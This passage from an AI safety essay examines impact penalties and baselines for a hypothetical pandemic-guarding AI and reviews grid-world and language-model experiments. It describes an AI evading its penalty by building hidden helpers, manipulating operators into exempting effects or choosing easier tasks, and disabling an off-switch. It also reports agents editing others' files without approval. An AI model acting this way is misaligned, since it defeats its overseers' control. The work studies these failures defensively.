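An AI can also make its own backup. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI builds a second AI during one task, and together they take the same steps the first would have taken alone, so the second seems to add no impact. During the next task, each AI treats the other as its backup.

Designers could penalize the AI for the helper's effect on later tasks, but an AI that must keep its impact low across all its tasks has a reason to change the world in advance so that its later actions have less impact. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that uses tiny machines to paint cars and also has them quietly take control of the weather. The weather would no longer be chaotic, so the AI's later actions would no longer disturb it.

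The stepwise inaction baseline is the easiest to escape with a helper. After building the helper, the AI does nothing. Its latest action is then always the no-op, so the actual world matches the baseline and the penalty is zero, whatever the helper does. Building a helper can be good engineering. Without rollouts, a guardian that adjusts the air pressure every minute incurs a penalty of 100 units each time, which it could avoid by installing an automatic controller. But it could also avoid a penalty for taking over the laboratories by building a helper to do it.

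Inaction rollouts close much of this gap. The AI incurs the penalty when it builds the helper, because the forecast in which it then stays idle includes whatever the helper goes on to do. From then on, it is in much the same position as an AI under an inaction baseline that started on the day it built the helper. But the AI incurs no penalty for what the helper does after the forecast ends.

Under the ordinary inaction baseline, a helper gains the guardian little if the deviation measure tracks the state of the world. A helper that takes over the laboratories disturbs air pressures, stock prices and travel as much as the guardian would. Attainable utility, which designers chose in order to limit power, is the most vulnerable to helpers because it measures what the guardian itself could achieve. A helper that ignores the guardian's commands can become very powerful while the guardian's own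 abilities stay close to the baseline. Relative reachability is less vulnerable, but only because it never penalized gains in power.

### Persuading the people who set the terms

An AI that plans across several tasks also has a reason to influence which tasks it gets. Yudkowsky points out that it may steer its programmers towards lower-impact tasks. A guardian scores better on a leak it can stop by sealing one building than on one that needs a quarantine, so it might play down the larger threats or describe them as somebody else's job.

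The guardian can also gain by changing which effects the penalty counts. Suppose the operators can exempt some effects, and the guardian asks them to exempt control of the laboratories, which accounts for 335 of the 400 units in the footprint of permanent control, the most drastic measure. Measured against inaction with λ at 0.05, permanent control would then score 146.6 points and the quarantine 145.25. The guardian would gain 1.35 points by persuading the operators, and the conversation itself would have a tiny footprint.

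Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies the same conflict in agents that learn their values from people while they act. Such an agent acts on its current values while people are still deciding its later ones, so it has a motive to manipulate the process. Armstrong gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely.

Designers can make an agent indifferent to a decision by adjusting its score so that it expects the same total whatever people decide. Here they would subtract 1.35 points whenever the operators granted the exemption, so the guardian would gain nothing by persuading them. It would also gain nothing by informing them, so they couldn't rely on it to warn them of a mistake. The adjustment also has to be exact. If the designers subtracted only 1 point, the guardian would still gain 0.35 points from an exemption and have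 a reason to seek one.

### An agency that is out of practice

The institutional baseline depends on an agency that the guardian may replace in practice. Suppose the guardian has dealt with every laboratory leak in a country for ten years. The health agency has closed its night desk, the officials who sealed laboratories have retired, and nobody has trained successors. When the next leak comes, designers can compare the guardian with the agency as it is now, as it was on the day of deployment, or as it would have been if nobody had deployed the guardian.

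If the designers use the agency as it is now, the guardian can shift the baseline towards inaction by doing the agency's job well, even if the designers change nothing. At first the agency would limit travel in time, and with λ at 0.4 the guardian does the same. Suppose that ten years later the agency would respond in time to only one leak in five. The baseline then contains an expected outbreak of 810 units and 6 units of measures. Doing nothing is 196 units away from this baseline, and closing the laboratory is 711 units away. The extra 515 units carry a penalty of 206 points, but closing the laboratory earns only 180, so the guardian lets the pathogen out.

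The updated version also gives the guardian a reason to rewrite the agency's plans. With λ at 0.05, a guardian that quarantines the city scores about 194 points when the agency would limit travel. If the agency instead planned to take permanent control of all biology laboratories, the guardian could do that itself and score almost 200. Officials who haven't handled a leak for ten years would probably welcome its help with the plan. The guardian has some reason to keep the agency competent, since the same quarantine scores only 155 when the agency responds to one leak in five. But it would gain most from a competent agency whose plans match its own.

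A frozen agency, described as it was on the day of deployment, can't drift or be changed by persuasion, but its tools and powers become outdated. Suppose a quick infection test appears, and screening travellers would now work as well as limiting travel and have a smaller footprint. The old agency had no test and would have limited travel, so the guardian is penalised 40 units for choosing the gentler measure. Or suppose parliament now requires a judge's order for any limit on travel. The frozen agency would still impose its limits without one, so the guardian is penalised for obeying the new law.

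Measuring against the agency that would have existed without the guardian has one advantage over the other two baselines. That agency would still have its night desk and trained staff, so if the deviation measure covers such things, losing them counts as part of the guardian's impact. The guardian then has a reason to keep the officials in practice, for instance by leaving small leaks to them or running exercises.

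But designers have to estimate how ten years without the guardian would have gone, and nobody can check the estimate. If the guardian makes the estimate, it can bias the result. Without this guardian, an agency might also have bought another AI, which would bring back the problem of the two guardians. Designers could get evidence by keeping one region without a guardian, where officials go on handling leaks themselves. People in that region would bear a higher risk of an epidemic to provide a baseline for everyone else, so they should have a say in the arrangement.

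| Version of the agency | How the guardian can move it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| As it is now | By taking over its work or shaping its plans | A strong penalty can end with the guardian doing nothing |
| As it was on the day of deployment | It can't | Tools, threats and laws go out of date |
| As it would be if nobody had deployed the guardian | Only by influencing the forecast | Nobody can check the forecast |

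The frozen version is the safest choice for deciding how much force the guardian may use, provided that people revise it at set intervals without the guardian's involvement. The third version is too uncertain for that, but designers could use it to judge which skills people have lost.

### Fixing the default before anyone knows the price

A recent proposal from insurance applies a similar rule to ordinary AI agents. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, wants a company that runs an AI agent to pay a toll for each action with outside effects that the agent can't easily reverse, such as a payment or a deletion. The toll compares the action with a safe default:

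toll = risk of loss after the action − risk of loss after the safe default

The default is the action that serves the same purpose but commits the company to the least. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is recording the proposed deletion. Software subtracts a cautious estimate of each action's toll from a reserve. If the estimate exceeds what remains in the reserve, the software blocks the action, carries out the default or asks a person. As long as the estimates are high enough, the total toll of the actions that go ahead can't exceed the original reserve.

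The contract fixes the default for each action in advance, because a company that could choose the default after seeing the toll would pick whichever one made its action look cheapest. Designers have the same reason to name a guardian's institution before any leak.

This part of Chen's idea carries over well. The contract fixes a rule that gives a default for each situation, so designers could fix a rule such as "whatever the published plan requires for this class of pathogen". *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes by their recorded features, and the AI's own description of an action doesn't affect its class. The line between small and large payments also stays the same however much reserve is left, so a rich company can't have a large refund treated as a small one. A guardian's classes of threat should work the same way, with limits that don't depend on its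 remaining impact budget or its own estimate of the danger.

A default fixed in advance restrains a guardian only if the default would itself deal with the threat. Chen's actual defaults suit a guardian badly because, for the most serious classes, they are to log the action, draft it for approval or pass it to a person, and all of these assume that somebody will respond in time. Suppose the designers count both the outbreak and the footprint as losses and use plain expected values. If the person on call would limit travel in time, the default leads to a loss of 80 units and permanent control to a loss of 401, so permanent control has a toll of 321. If nobody answers, the default leads to a loss of 1,000. Permanent control then reduces the loss, and Chen sets no toll for actions that reduce risk, so even an empty reserve wouldn't stop the takeover. If the default instead closes the laboratory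 automatically, it leads to a loss of 105, and permanent control has a toll of 296.

The toll also applies only to actions, so a guardian that stands by while the pathogen escapes incurs no toll. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) addresses a smaller version of this problem, in which AI models often produce commands the software can't read. If the contract treats an unreadable command as a harmless default with no toll, a company may profit from using an unreliable model. Chen proposes a fee each time such a failure goes to a person. For a guardian, the penalty for failing to act has to be much larger, as it is when the baseline contains a rescue.

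The same paper covers companies that spread their actions over subsidiaries or proxy agents. Chen adds up the exposure of everything under common control before calculating the toll, which would also work against an AI's helpers and backups. Suppose the toll is the square of the total exposure. One agent with an exposure of 10 pays 100, while two agents with 5 each, charged separately, pay 25 apiece, or 50 together. Under Chen's rule, the pair also pays 100. This assumes that the insurer can see who controls what. Auditors can usually find a subsidiary, but an AI that wanted to hide a helper might succeed, so the rule protects people mainly against the backups they already know about.

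Chen doesn't claim that tolls make an agent behave better, partly because there may be no safer substitute for an action, in which case the agent refuses to act. A guardian does this when the toll on the only adequate measure exceeds its reserve.

Even if the rule is fixed, the guardian could still shift the baseline through the rule's inputs, which include its own estimate of the threat. Any rule that lasts ten years will also need amending, which gives the guardian and its operators another opportunity to shift the baseline. If amendments took effect only after a delay, perhaps of a year, nobody could change the baseline for an emergency that had already begun.

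## What experiments with AI agents have tested

The figures so far come from invented examples, which show what each baseline rewards but not how a trained agent behaves. Researchers have tested impact penalties on trained agents since 2018, mostly by giving the agent an ordinary task, such as reaching a square on a grid, and checking what it damages on the way. In one of the oldest tests, the agent's task is instead to save something.

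### A vase, a dish of sushi and an off-switch

Krakovna and colleagues published their comparison of baselines in 2018 and revised it in 2019. They trained agents in small grid worlds by tabular Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much reward each action brings in each situation and corrects it by trial and error. They combined the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and plain unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline). Each agent trained for 10,000 rounds, and they averaged the results of 20 runs with different random choices. A score hidden from the agent ran from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the wanted one.

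In the sushi restaurant, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a certain square, and it gets there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility removed the dish and scored 0. Unreachability avoided this only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's choices. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every measure.

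In the vase test, the agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt. The task is a small version of preventing a catastrophe, since the vase will be lost unless the agent acts. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so a penalty had little room to improve the result and could easily make it worse. With the inaction baseline, most versions scored 0 because the agent put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise inaction baseline, every version kept the vase safe.

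The starting-state baseline also did well with the vase, for the same reason it failed with the sushi. In both environments, a belt carries an object towards an irreversible end, and the baseline gives the agent a reason to stop the object. People want the vase saved and the sushi eaten, but a record of the starting state doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The agent did leave the vase safe under a few versions of the penalty that used the inaction baseline. These versions counted only lost options and ignored how long an option takes to regain. Lifting a vase is reversible, so they didn't penalize it and the agent had nothing to offset. Counting only losses had a drawback in the off-switch test, where an operator's switch ends the round before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability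 and attainable utility that counted only losses, but left it alone under the versions that also counted gains.

A fourth world, Box, tests the deviation measure more than the baseline. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. With relative reachability or attainable utility as the measure, the agent took the longer, safe route under every baseline. With unreachability, it never did, because that measure gives the maximum penalty whichever way the agent moves the box.

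| Baseline and measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, relative reachability or attainable utility | Takes the dish | Saves the vase | Safe route | Leaves it alone |
| Inaction, relative reachability, losses only, delay ignored | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase | Safe route | Disables it |
| Inaction, relative reachability or attainable utility, gains and losses | Leaves the dish | Puts the vase back | Safe route | Leaves it alone |
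| Stepwise inaction, relative reachability or attainable utility | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase | Safe route | Not run |

No version with the inaction baseline passed all four tests. Each version that counted only losses protected the vase, resisted the operator, or did both. Those that counted gains accepted the operator's switch but let the vase break. A guardian's designers would face the same choice with an epidemic in place of the vase. Krakovna and colleagues didn't run the stepwise baseline in the off-switch world because their way of computing inaction rollouts assumes that outcomes are certain, and in that world they are not.

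The successes in the table are weaker evidence than the failures. For every combination in every world, the team tried all eight values of λ and kept the one with the best hidden score, so a combination succeeded if even one value worked and failed only if none did. A real designer has no hidden score to help find a value that works. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which nobody has for a city.

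The vase test leaves out most of what makes preventing a catastrophe hard. The agent has only one way to save the vase, and it disturbs nothing else, so the agent can't use too much force. The vase also needs no more protection once it is off the belt. The test can show whether a penalty makes an agent undo a rescue, but not whether it makes an agent choose a rescue that disturbs little else.

### Random goals, and a larger world

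Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests in 2019. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. It earned 1 point for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect. The penalty used attainable utility with a stepwise inaction baseline. The goals in the collection were random, so they contained no information about crates or people. The collection usually had thirty goals, but five were enough.

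The agent that learned purely by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead when comparing its action with doing nothing. The team also built agents that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, one for each of the three baselines, and tested them against relative reachability with the inaction baseline. They report that their variants compared favourably with it across the grid worlds.

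Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by everything the agent could achieve after a no-op. Reaching the goal ends the round, so the agent can no longer achieve any other goal, and because of that division the penalty is always exactly λ. The agent therefore gets 1 − λ for finishing and never finishes if λ is above 1, so a designer setting λ can start at 1 and work down. But this depends on the task being worth 1 point and ending when the agent succeeds, and guarding against leaks is a task that doesn't end.

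The worlds in these tests have only dozens of possible states. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that penalties of this kind needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested such a penalty in the SafeLife test suite. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and its levels have billions of possible states. The agent earns points for building or clearing patterns of cells, and its side effects are the damage it does to green patterns unrelated to the task.

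The team again used attainable utility with a one-step no-op comparison, but with only one goal. A small neural network derived that goal from 100,000 steps of random wandering. They compared this agent with one that had no penalty and one that lost points for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level.

In the easiest building task, the penalized agent did 28% as much damage as the unpenalized one and earned slightly more reward. In a task of clearing red cells, it did about three quarters as much damage for the same reward. In a building task with more green cells, it did 63% as much damage and earned less reward. In the last task, where sources keep producing new yellow cells at random, it did 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward. The gains in reward are surprising because SafeLife's creators had guessed that avoiding side effects would always reduce performance.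 Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning.

The agent that compared each cell with its starting value did less damage than the attainable utility agent in two of the three tasks where nothing changes on its own, though it always earned less. In the task with yellow cells, it usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. The sushi agent did its job while it interfered, but an agent in a larger changing world may do neither. A guardian's world changes constantly, so this is fairly strong evidence against using the starting state as its baseline.

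The penalty's strength, λ, normally rose to 0.1 during training. As expected, the agent became more cautious when the team let λ rise to 0.5, and it stopped moving when they let λ rise further.

SafeLife would also need changes before it could test a guardian, because it measures side effects against an inaction baseline. Its side-effect score is the distance between the green patterns at the end of a level and those that would have existed had the level run without the agent. If an agent rescued a green pattern from spreading yellow cells, the score would count the rescue as damage. The team also evaluated agents on their training levels, whereas a guardian has to handle emergencies it hasn't seen.

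### Penalties on agents that use language models

Recent agents are mostly built from language models, and researchers no longer always train the penalty into them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati apply it from outside. The agent proposes several actions and rates each one. A panel of weaker models, the overseers, also scores each action, and the penalty is the total gap between their scores for that action and their scores for a baseline action. A program then carries out the action with the highest rating minus λ times the penalty. After each choice it adjusts λ:

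new λ = λ + η · (harm − α)

Harm ranges from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. λ rises after a harmful action and falls a little after a harmless one.

The baseline action differs between tasks. In the main experiment, the agent tried to fix 300 real software bugs, with three proposed fixes for each. The most thorough fix had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw, which the experimenters had told the agent to hide there. The baseline was the fix made with the least effort. A program that always chose the baseline solved 12% of the bugs and let no flaws through. One that always chose the most thorough fix solved 29% and let flaws through in 55% of cases. With α at 5%, the method solved 14.3% and let flaws through in 5.0% of cases. With α at 25%, those figures rose to 19.7% and 21.0%.

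In text adventure games where players can lie, steal or betray, the baseline was the available option that broke the fewest ethical rules. In one game, with α at 10%, avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% of choices, and the reward fell from 54 to 49. An agent that always chose the baseline earned 35. When every option was bad, the agent faced no penalty for picking the least bad one, and a catastrophe-preventing AI needs the same allowance.

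A third test used a grid where the number of animals in the agent's way rose and fell with the seasons, and the baseline was staying put. Overman and Bayati compared their method, which adjusts λ, with an attainable-utility agent whose λ stayed at 0.2. In a summer run of 70 steps, the agent with the fixed λ did 88 units of harm and once waited 24 steps in a row, while the adjusting agent did 61 units and never waited more than 14 steps in a row. The fixed λ was too strict in some seasons and too lax in others. The outbreak example showed the same problem with a λ chosen for one size of threat.

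These baselines are closer to a minimal response than to inaction, because in the first two tasks the default is a real attempt or a real choice. But they lack the rule's other requirement, a set probability of success. The least-effort fix worked for about one bug in eight, and a baseline that stopped one leak in eight would be a weak defence.

Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the baseline action for the bug-fixing task, including the option that their overseers rated highest on average. With α at 10%, the share of flawed fixes stayed between 9.8% and 11.1% in every case. But λ adjusts to hold the rate near α whatever the baseline, so the stable rate doesn't show how much useful work the agent did under each one, which is what a guardian's designers would most want to know.

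The method's guarantee doesn't fit a guardian for two reasons. It assumes that the baseline action never does harm, but doing nothing during a leak does. It also covers only average harm over a long run. In the bug-fixing experiment η was 0.3, so with α at 5% each harmless action lowered λ by 0.015 and each harmful one raised it by 0.285, which means that 19 harmless actions cancelled one harmful one. If a guardian made one harmless routine decision a day, λ would fall from 0.3 to zero in 20 days. The guardian would then meet its first emergency with no penalty on a takeover, and λ would rise only after it had done harm. Overman and Bayati say that their method doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside a check on each action.

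### A price on harm to people who are absent

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a simpler penalty. They had pairs of language-model agents work on simulated company software. Each agent owned some of the files, and a reviewer had to approve any change that one agent needed in the other's files. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stopped answering. Although the agents had no shared reward, a file's owner often made the change without approval, which the researchers call a favour.

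Some tasks were designed so that the obvious change did what the requesting agent needed but broke a service belonging to a team with no agent present, while a more careful change satisfied everyone. For example, an owner could raise a size limit for the whole company or add a separate limit for the one service that needed it.

In the penalty experiment, both agents were copies of GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They lost 10 points for every test of the absent teams' software that failed, and earned 10 for every test of their own task that passed. The experiment covered 20 sequences of 10 trap tasks. The agents did favours in 77.5% of tasks without the penalty and in 70.5% with it, and the harmful share of those favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. Two other groups faced no penalty but received an automatic report on what the previous task's changes had broken. The percentages correspond to these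 counts out of 200 tasks:

| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no report | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty, with a running record of points lost | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report of the failures and the files behind them | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report that also names the exact change responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and the number of harmless ones rose even though the total fell. But the penalized agents also received a running record of what they had lost. Agents given information without the penalty did 36 harmful favours, compared with 34 for the penalized agents, and 31 more harmless ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty itself from the effect of the information.

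Information would probably not work as well for a guardian. The agents improved over ten similar tasks, but a guardian may face only one emergency of a given kind in its lifetime. It could rehearse in simulation, though, and a report on what it broke in each rehearsal would be easy to add.

In one matched pair of runs, the penalty prevented a harmless change. Without the penalty, an owner gave a service its own exception to the rule on how long to keep logs. With it, the owner agreed that the same proposal was fine but left the edit to the reviewer, who was no longer answering, so the change never happened. A guardian that waited in this way for an absent director would let the pathogen escape.

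The penalty in this study measures harm rather than change. Every task began with a clean copy of the software in which the absent teams' tests passed, and only the agents changed it, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. The designers also wrote a test for each thing they cared about, although impact penalties were meant to make such a list unnecessary. The researchers described the scoring to the agents in words instead of training them on the penalized reward, so the result depends on how much weight a model gives that description.

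The choice of model mattered at least as much. In the main runs, which had no penalty, the share of favours in trap tasks that were harmful was at most 1.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 42.5% and 75.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The penalty experiment used only GPT-6 Luna.

In a smaller run of 100 tasks with the reviewer always available, favours disappeared, and the requesting agents completed 93% of their tasks instead of 54%. The reviewer in this simulation approves only harmless changes, so it is a competent institution on a very small scale. Choudhury and colleagues scored the agents by the damage to absent teams. Someone using the same software could instead score them by their distance from the change the reviewer would have approved, which would be an institutional baseline.

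The teaching experiment by Cohen and colleagues also used a baseline similar to an institutional one. The AI had to stay close to the usual behavior of the language model it was built on, but the experiment involved no approaching harm.

### An experiment that would compare all four

None of these experiments compares the smallest sufficient response or an institution's response with the two inaction baselines on a task where the AI must avert a large harm. Researchers could make this comparison with existing methods. The simplest version is a simulation of the failing laboratory in which containment breaks at random times and the guardian can take any of the measures from the outbreak example, including screening travellers. The simulation has to continue for a year after each leak to catch a guardian that unseals the building or keeps the locks. It also needs an off-switch, some changes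 that people want, and a second kind of fault that the guardian can hold back only by constant adjustment.

The researchers would train four guardians that differ only in their baseline. Two more, both without a penalty, would serve as comparisons. One of these would receive a report on the damage after each round, because Choudhury and colleagues found that reports could achieve much of what a penalty does.

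The two inaction baselines come from running the simulation with the guardian idle. To find the minimal response, a program can search every plan in a small simulation for the one with the smallest footprint that reaches the required probability. The researchers should then repeat the test with forecasts that are wrong by a few percentage points, since this baseline is sensitive to such errors. To find what the institution would do, experienced health officials would play through the same emergencies with the guardian's evidence and a realistic time limit. Half of their recorded decisions would define the baseline, and the other half would be used to test how well a model built from the first half predicts officials' decisions.

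λ needs different treatment from the grid-world studies. If the researchers tuned it for each baseline against a hidden score, they would conceal the thing most worth knowing, which is how easily a designer could miss the useful range. They could instead run every guardian at the same 12 values, from 0.001 to 300, each about three times the last, and report at how many of them it stops the outbreak without taking permanent control. They should also choose λ on small outbreaks and then test it on one ten times as large. The outbreak arithmetic predicts that a guardian measured against inaction will then stand by, and that one measured against a closed laboratory won't.

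Researchers should report these results separately: how often the guardian stopped the outbreak, how large its footprint was, which powers it still held a year later, whether it touched the off-switch, and what it damaged that the epidemic would have ruined anyway. A single total would depend on how much they weigh a lost freedom against a case of disease.

Takeovers may be rare, so the experiment needs many runs. If a guardian never takes control in 300 runs, the researchers can be about 95% confident that it does so less than 1% of the time. Running every combination of four baselines, 12 values of λ and two outbreak sizes 300 times takes 28,800 runs. That is feasible on a small grid but expensive with language models, so experiments with language models would probably have to test fewer values of λ.

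A simulated company network under attack by malware may be a better setting than the laboratory for testing language models. The guardian's options would range from isolating one machine to taking permanent control of them all. Tests of each department's software would measure the footprint, as they did for the absent teams, and experienced security engineers could provide the institutional baseline by handling the same attacks.

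A guardian might also pass because it isn't good enough at pursuing its reward to find the bad plan. Before trusting a good result, the researchers should reward the same agent directly for unsealing the building, or for keeping the locks, and check whether it learns to do so. If it doesn't, its good behaviour under a penalty is no evidence about the baseline.
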